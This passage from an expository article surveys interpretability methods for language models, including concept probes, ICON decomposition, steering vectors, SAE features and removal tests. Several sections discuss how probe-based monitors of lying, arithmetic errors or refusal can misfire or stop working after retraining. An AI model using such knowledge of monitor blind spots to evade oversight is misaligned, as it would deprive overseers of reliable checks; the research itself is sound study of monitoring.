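A probe for one concept can also detect a different concept when only the latter is in the activations. Suppose a layer of a brain-scan model encodes a person's sex but nothing about income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5 in the test data. A linear probe for income can then explain 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in income from sex alone. The same probe would explain none of the variation in a population where sex and income are uncorrelated.

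Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that this problem affects every method that tests concepts one at a time, including linear probes and CAVs. An ordinary probe predicts a concept from the activations, whereas their method measures how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains once the others are taken into account. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models and calls it an *encoding probe*, a term from neuroscience.

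The ICON method takes a set of labelled concepts, together with the outcome that the network predicts, and works as follows:

1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates that vary together as much as possible. Subtract what they account for and repeat, so that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This technique is called partial least squares.
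2. For each pair of sums, rank the concepts by weight. Let the highest-ranked concept explain as much of the variation in the activation sum as it can, let the next explain only what is left, and continue down the list.
3. Add up each concept's contributions over all the pairs. Report any variation that no concept explains as a separate share, so that the shares total 100%.

In the example, sex would rank first and explain everything, and income would get nothing.

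Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images for which they knew how much each concept influenced the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at two internal layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the network's final output, one alternative had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15. They also tested concepts with no influence on the network. As these concepts' correlation with influential ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave them grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance from ICON grew at most 1.2-fold.

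They then trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without the outline of a microscope lens, and added this artifact to a series of test sets in which its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the artifact also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. ICON's score stayed below 1% at the last two layers. In classifiers trained on pictures with the artifact, ICON's score at the output rose with the amount of exposure, up to 43%.

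The right answer was unknown for brain scans, so the researchers checked ICON's results in other ways. One network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy. A linear probe gave importance to sex, drinking itself and several health measures, whereas ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which supports ICON's result. In a second network, which estimated a person's age, the probe ranked employment status highest after age. ICON gave it almost no importance, and a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after controlling for age and other concepts.

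ICON has its own bias, because when two concepts overlap, step 2 gives the shared variation to the stronger one. If a network used both sex and income, ICON could give income too little credit. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention that reduces false alarms, and they recommend follow-up tests for any concept the method identifies. They also warn that ICON assumes linear encoding, so a concept like "country" in the puzzle model would mostly end up in the unexplained share, along with anything missing from the list of concepts.

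Some of the probe's supposed errors, such as its score for the lens outline, would not matter for monitoring, which only requires the information to be readable. The danger is that a direction called "income" actually tracks sex. ICON can show that the named concept explains little by itself, but it does not supply a better detector, because the directions it computes represent mixtures of concepts.

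### Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one

To test whether a missed concept is represented nonlinearly, researchers usually train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If the nonlinear probe does much better on held-out examples, the activations contain information that the linear probe can't extract. In the puzzle model, the nonlinear probe's AUROC was 0.50 higher than the linear probe's for "country" and about the same for the other seven properties.

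Differences this large seem to be unusual in real language models. A small nonlinear network was no better than a linear probe at detecting vulnerable code. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used both kinds of probe on a model's activations before it answered a question, to predict how difficult people would find the question and whether the model would get it right. The two kinds were about equally good at predicting difficulty, and nonlinear probes were little or no better at predicting success under ordinary conditions. The exception was predicting success for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when it was set to reason at length, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76. But long reasoning harmed the nonlinear probes more than the linear ones when they had to predict the model's exact success rate.

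A gap between the probes doesn't prove that the concept lacks a direction. In the example with three concepts in two dimensions, A has a direction, but only a nonlinear method can recover it when other concepts interfere. The definition of the gap also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of a linear reading from that of a nonlinear one and treats a large difference as a sign of nonlinear encoding. Its linear reading uses the step that turns the model's final activations into words, so a large difference could also arise when a concept has a direction that this step doesn't read.

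Nonlinear probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained one to name an object's colour from the activations of six language models. The correct colour was among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time, but the same kind of probe scored 88–99% when the colours were randomly reassigned. One likely reason is that there are few common colour words, so ten guesses cover most of them. The probe's success on the real colours therefore doesn't show that colour was readable in every model.

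The control can't rule out that a powerful probe computes the concept instead of reading it from the activation. In the lying example, the activation contains what the model believes and what it asserts, but doesn't separately represent whether they match. A nonlinear probe could easily learn to compare the two coordinates and detect every lie. It would also pass the control, because it would fail on randomly assigned labels. Yet the network may never have made the comparison. This doesn't matter for monitoring as long as the probe works on new data, but the probe's success wouldn't show that the network represents lying and that the linear probe merely failed to find it.

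## Does a direction that changes behaviour also detect the concept?

A successful probe doesn't show that the network itself uses the concept, so researchers often look for a second kind of evidence. They add the direction to a model's activations while it writes, and check whether the output changes as the direction's name predicts:

a′ = a + αv

This is called *steering*, and α is its strength. Steering tests whether adding a vector to the activations introduces a concept, not whether the vector can detect that concept in activations the model produced without steering. A vector may do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so if adding a "baseball" direction makes a model write about baseball, that doesn't confirm that the direction detects baseball.

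### Reading and writing

In the earlier example with activations (c + e, e), where c is the strength of the concept and e is noise, the weights (1, −1) recover c exactly. But the network writes the concept along (1, 0), since raising c changes only the first coordinate. Used as a detector, (1, 0) gives c + e, so noise can hide a clear example of the concept. Steering by adding t times (1, −1) produces (c + e + t, e − t), which raises c by 2t but also lowers e by t. If e were the formality of the text, the output would also become less formal.

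Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, state the general rule for image classifiers. Let the activation be c·s + e·d, where s is the direction along which the network writes the concept and d is a *distractor*, meaning anything unrelated to it. A vector w reads c exactly if

w · d = 0 and w · s = 1

Neither condition requires w to point the same way as s. The reading vector shows where in a picture the concept is, and the writing vector shows how the network's prediction would change if there were more of it. Given the scores z = w · a, the writing direction can be estimated as

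s ≈ cov(a, z) / var(z)

which is how much each coordinate typically changes when the score rises by 1. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (1, 0), as it should.

If labels for "present" and "absent" replace the scores, the same formula gives the direction of the difference of means, but not its length. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore recommend the difference of means as a CAV over a trained classifier's weights. They tested both on three image datasets in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The resulting change in the activation shows the direction in which the network encodes the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The support vector machine was better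 at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

The difference mattered when Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 to stop relying on the timestamp, by penalising its use of the timestamp's direction. Before retraining, 62% of the evidence for the network's predictions came from the timestamp area. Retraining with directions from four kinds of classifier reduced this to between 54% and 60%, while using the difference of means reduced it to 26%. In two other networks, neither kind of direction made much difference. Pahde and colleagues still think classifier weights may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. *SwordBench* (2026) reports a similar division for image models. Support vector machines and logistic regression detected concepts best, while simpler statistical methods sometimes detected them less well but found truer directions in cleaner datasets.

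These results depend on the distractor being unrelated to the labels. Otherwise, the difference of means includes the distractor and is wrong both for detecting the concept and for changing behaviour.

There is also a mathematical reason to keep the two kinds of vector apart. Suppose that one coordinate is recorded on a scale that makes its values ten times larger. The concept's effect on that coordinate becomes ten times larger too, but a probe's weight for it has to shrink to a tenth to give the same score. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, accordingly call adding a probe's weights to an activation a type mismatch. They study the last step of a language model, which gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(a · g), where g is a vector belonging to that token. Their alternative, *dual steering*, works in three steps:

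1. Average the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to the tokens.
2. Add the probe's weights to this average instead of to the activation.
3. Find the activation that would produce the new average, and continue from there.

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches any given probe score with the smallest possible change in the output probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with a probe for third-person verbs. Ordinary steering made the unrelated word "to" more likely along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from words like "operate" to words like "operates". The proof assumes that the probe captures the concept, and it applies directly only to activations that feed the final step, where the model computes its output probabilities.

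### Influential directions that detect badly

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn reading and writing vectors together, without labels. To check that the two vectors in each pair belong together, they altered images to raise a detector's score and recorded which way the activations moved. In two real networks, the movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the writing vector for about 90% of the pairs. This supports the pairing but not the names, which they assigned afterwards by finding the best match in a labelled dataset.

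They also compared their directions with others in a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. Each row of the table covers 512 directions. Precision and recall measure how well the directions detect the concepts they are named for in small image patches. Influence, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how consistently moving the activation along a direction raises or lowers the network's predictions.

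| Directions | Precision | Recall | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of greatest variation | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Single neurons | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Learned pairs | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The most influential directions were the worst detectors. Moving an activation along a direction of high variation understandably affects the output, but such a direction may mix many concepts. Even the learned pairs missed about four in five patches that contained the named concept, partly because the best available name was sometimes a poor fit.

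### The same methods on both tasks

*AxBench* (2025) measures detection and steering for the same methods, using 500 concepts and two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For each concept, the detection test has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of them near misses. In the steering test, the model follows ten ordinary instructions while the researchers steer it towards the concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

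3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

One low rating is enough to make the final score low, so a model that only repeats the word "baseball" does badly.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature described as the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

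The first three methods were almost equally good at detection, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. The difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe, as the theory of reading and writing vectors predicts. The SAE features were much worse detectors than the probes but steered better. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, far higher than any of the methods. A vector trained only to make texts with the concept more probable scored 0.026.

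The researchers also chose an SAE feature for each concept using the labelled examples rather than the feature descriptions. This raised the average detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. On the larger model, features chosen using the examples had steering scores of 0.186 and 0.143 at two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for features chosen by description.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most when read as a next-word prediction. They call a feature an *input feature* if it fires on those tokens and an *output feature* if it makes the model produce them. In Gemma 2, early layers had mostly input features, and output features appeared in late layers. Few features scored highly on both measures.

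In one of their examples, a feature fires on the word "primary". Strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another feature, by contrast, promotes words for hair, and strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. But none of the tokens on which it fired most strongly were among the hair words it promotes. If it were named "hair" because of the steering result, it would probably be poor at detecting the word "hair". It may instead fire just before the word, when the model is about to output it.

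When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the average AxBench steering score on the larger model rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the average, so the scores before and after filtering cover different concepts. Their unfiltered features had also scored higher than the ones in AxBench, so other differences in the set-up explain some of the improvement over the original results.

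Better names seem to help as well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that fired on posts with a tag and not on others, using a version of the F1 score adjusted for rare concepts. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as heavily as a miss. The selected features steered nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting. Steering with them often produced the tagged topic even without a filter for features that affect the output.

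A feature named from labelled examples can therefore both detect its concept and steer the model's behaviour. But the adjusted score puts so much weight on false alarms that a feature could pass while missing many posts on its topic.

Training a vector specifically to steer can also make it a worse detector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that trains vectors on preferences between responses to improve steering. In Gemma 2 models, these vectors were worse at detecting concepts than vectors trained with an older method to make text containing the concept more probable.

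### Do steering vectors match the SAE features for their concepts?

If a steering vector represents a concept, we might expect it to resemble the SAE feature for that concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, on 950 concepts from AxBench and from CryptoBench, a collection on computer security. Shukla computed steering vectors with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, broke each vector down into SAE features and checked whether the concept's feature was among the top 20. It was for at most 0.4% of the concepts with any combination of method and layer.

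That is about four concepts in 950. Picking 20 features at random would find the right one for about one concept in 950 if the SAE had 16,384 features, a common size for this model. Shukla made 20 such comparisons, though, and none of the results was significantly better than chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Vectors calculated directly from activations resembled some SAE features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

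Shukla concludes that a direction's effect on behaviour is poor evidence that it represents a concept. However, the test assumes that the SAE features match their descriptions, and AxBench gives reason to doubt this. AxBench uses descriptions of SAE features as its concepts, so each concept has an obvious matching feature. Yet on average, that feature detected the concept much less well than one chosen with labelled examples. For many concepts, another feature evidently fits the description better, and Shukla's test would count a vector pointing towards that feature as a failure. Feature absorption could have the same effect by spreading a concept over several features.

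Arad and colleagues distinguish features that fire on texts about a concept from features that affect the output, and few features do both. Descriptions usually come from the texts on which a feature fires, but a vector that changes the output should resemble features that affect the output. A good steering vector could therefore be nearly perpendicular to the feature with the right description.

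The low recovery rate is weak evidence against the vectors, and it doesn't imply that they would fail as detectors, since differences of means detected AxBench's concepts well. The finding about formatting is more worrying because it concerns what the vectors contain, and because features for punctuation or layout are easier to name correctly than features for abstract ideas. If a vector consists largely of formatting, some of its success at detection may come from formatting that the positive examples share. Testing the same vectors on examples with matched formatting would help settle this.

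### One vector, four tasks

The linear representation hypothesis implies that a larger component along a direction means more of its concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt's note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports a counterexample to each claim.

In the first experiment, Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to a language model's activations steers it towards one task, such as answering in a negative tone. Adding α₂v steers it towards a second task instead, α₃v towards a third, and α₄v towards a fourth. If adding more of the vector added more of the concept, a greater strength would make the answers more negative instead of switching the model to another task. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer the model towards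 a different task, but their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

Results like these are possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. As α grows, the activation moves along a straight line, which can cross regions that those layers process quite differently. Gradient descent could adjust every coordinate of v to make the line cross four chosen regions. The experiment therefore proves that such directions exist, but not that directions computed from examples of a concept usually behave this way.

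One objection is that optimised vectors are unnatural, so their odd behaviour is weak evidence about the directions a network really uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that favours the alternatives. Averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are strange objects too, and optimised vectors steer better while damaging text quality less. Hewitt invites critics to propose a definition that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that one may exist.

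The reply is fair about steering, because any steering vector can produce activations that no text would produce. A more useful test for detection is whether the model's own activations behave as the hypothesis predicts when it reads ordinary text. Some evidence suggests that they do, such as Gupta and colleagues' results for sentences that were ambiguous between two days of the week.

Hewitt's experiments test only steering. If v has length 1, adding αv raises a detector's score by α. The four tasks would therefore appear as four levels of a single quantity, and a monitor named after the first task would be badly wrong about the other three, but only if the model's activations reached the same points when it performed the tasks without steering. A steering experiment can't show whether they do.

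Hewitt argues against relying on linearity in general, and for judging each method by strong tests of what it is supposed to do. Hewitt does not deny that linear probes work well, or that some directions may be truly linear.

### Can the model do without the direction?

Steering tests whether a direction is *sufficient* to change behaviour. It can succeed even if the direction is misnamed, as *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* shows with three language models that checked arithmetic. The researchers found a small set of directions that controlled the models' verdicts and could turn wrong ones into right ones. On new problems, a probe that used these directions to predict whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than guessing, while a probe for the model's own verdict was always right. The directions evidently carried the model's verdict, although the steering results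 had made them look like a representation of whether the arithmetic was correct. A monitor that used them to catch bad arithmetic would miss every error that the model had marked correct.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* tested *function vectors* on 12 tasks in six models. A function vector is the difference in mean activations between prompts with correct and incorrect worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector made the model perform the task at least some of the time, although the right answer could hardly ever be read from the unsteered activations at any layer. The reverse happened in three. Even the vectors that made a model more than 90% accurate gave incoherent lists when translated into words.

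The vectors here were read using the model's own final step for turning activations into words, so a trained probe might have found more. The vectors also seem to contain an instruction for the task rather than the answer. A vector for opposites might well detect that a model is giving opposites, even if it doesn't encode which word is the opposite of "hot".

A different test asks whether the direction is *necessary*. For a direction v of length 1, the researcher removes its part of the activation,

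a′ = a − (v · a)v

which sets the score to zero, and checks whether the behaviour stops. A direction can detect a concept and steer perfectly but still fail this test. Suppose a network stores the strength of a concept twice, as (c, c), and acts on it if either number exceeds 0.5. The direction (1, 0) detects the concept without error, and adding it triggers the behaviour. Removing it leaves (0, c), and the network acts as before.

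A monitor based on (1, 0) would work well as long as the two copies agreed. If further training stopped the network from writing the first copy, the behaviour would continue but the monitor would stop firing.

A direction can also fail the test because it mostly tracks something else. Suppose a model refuses a request when the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 0.5, and the second coordinate measures bluntness. Harmful training requests are blunt and have the activation (1, 3), while harmless ones have (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 3), or about (0.32, 0.95) after rescaling to length 1.

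| Request | Activation | Score | After removing the direction | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and blunt | (1, 3) | 3.16 | (0, 0) | No |
| Harmful and polite | (1, 0) | 0.32 | (0.9, −0.3) | Yes |

With a threshold of 1.58, halfway between the training scores, the detector misses the polite request. The removal test reveals this problem only on the polite request. On requests like the training examples, removing the direction stops the refusals, so the direction looks necessary. A necessity test therefore needs examples as varied as a detection test does.

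Both outcomes of a removal test can mislead in other ways. If the behaviour continues, later layers may have rebuilt the concept from what was left. This possibility also complicated Henry's comparison of layers. If the behaviour stops, removing the direction may have damaged the model. The researcher should therefore check that removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect and that the model can still do unrelated tasks.
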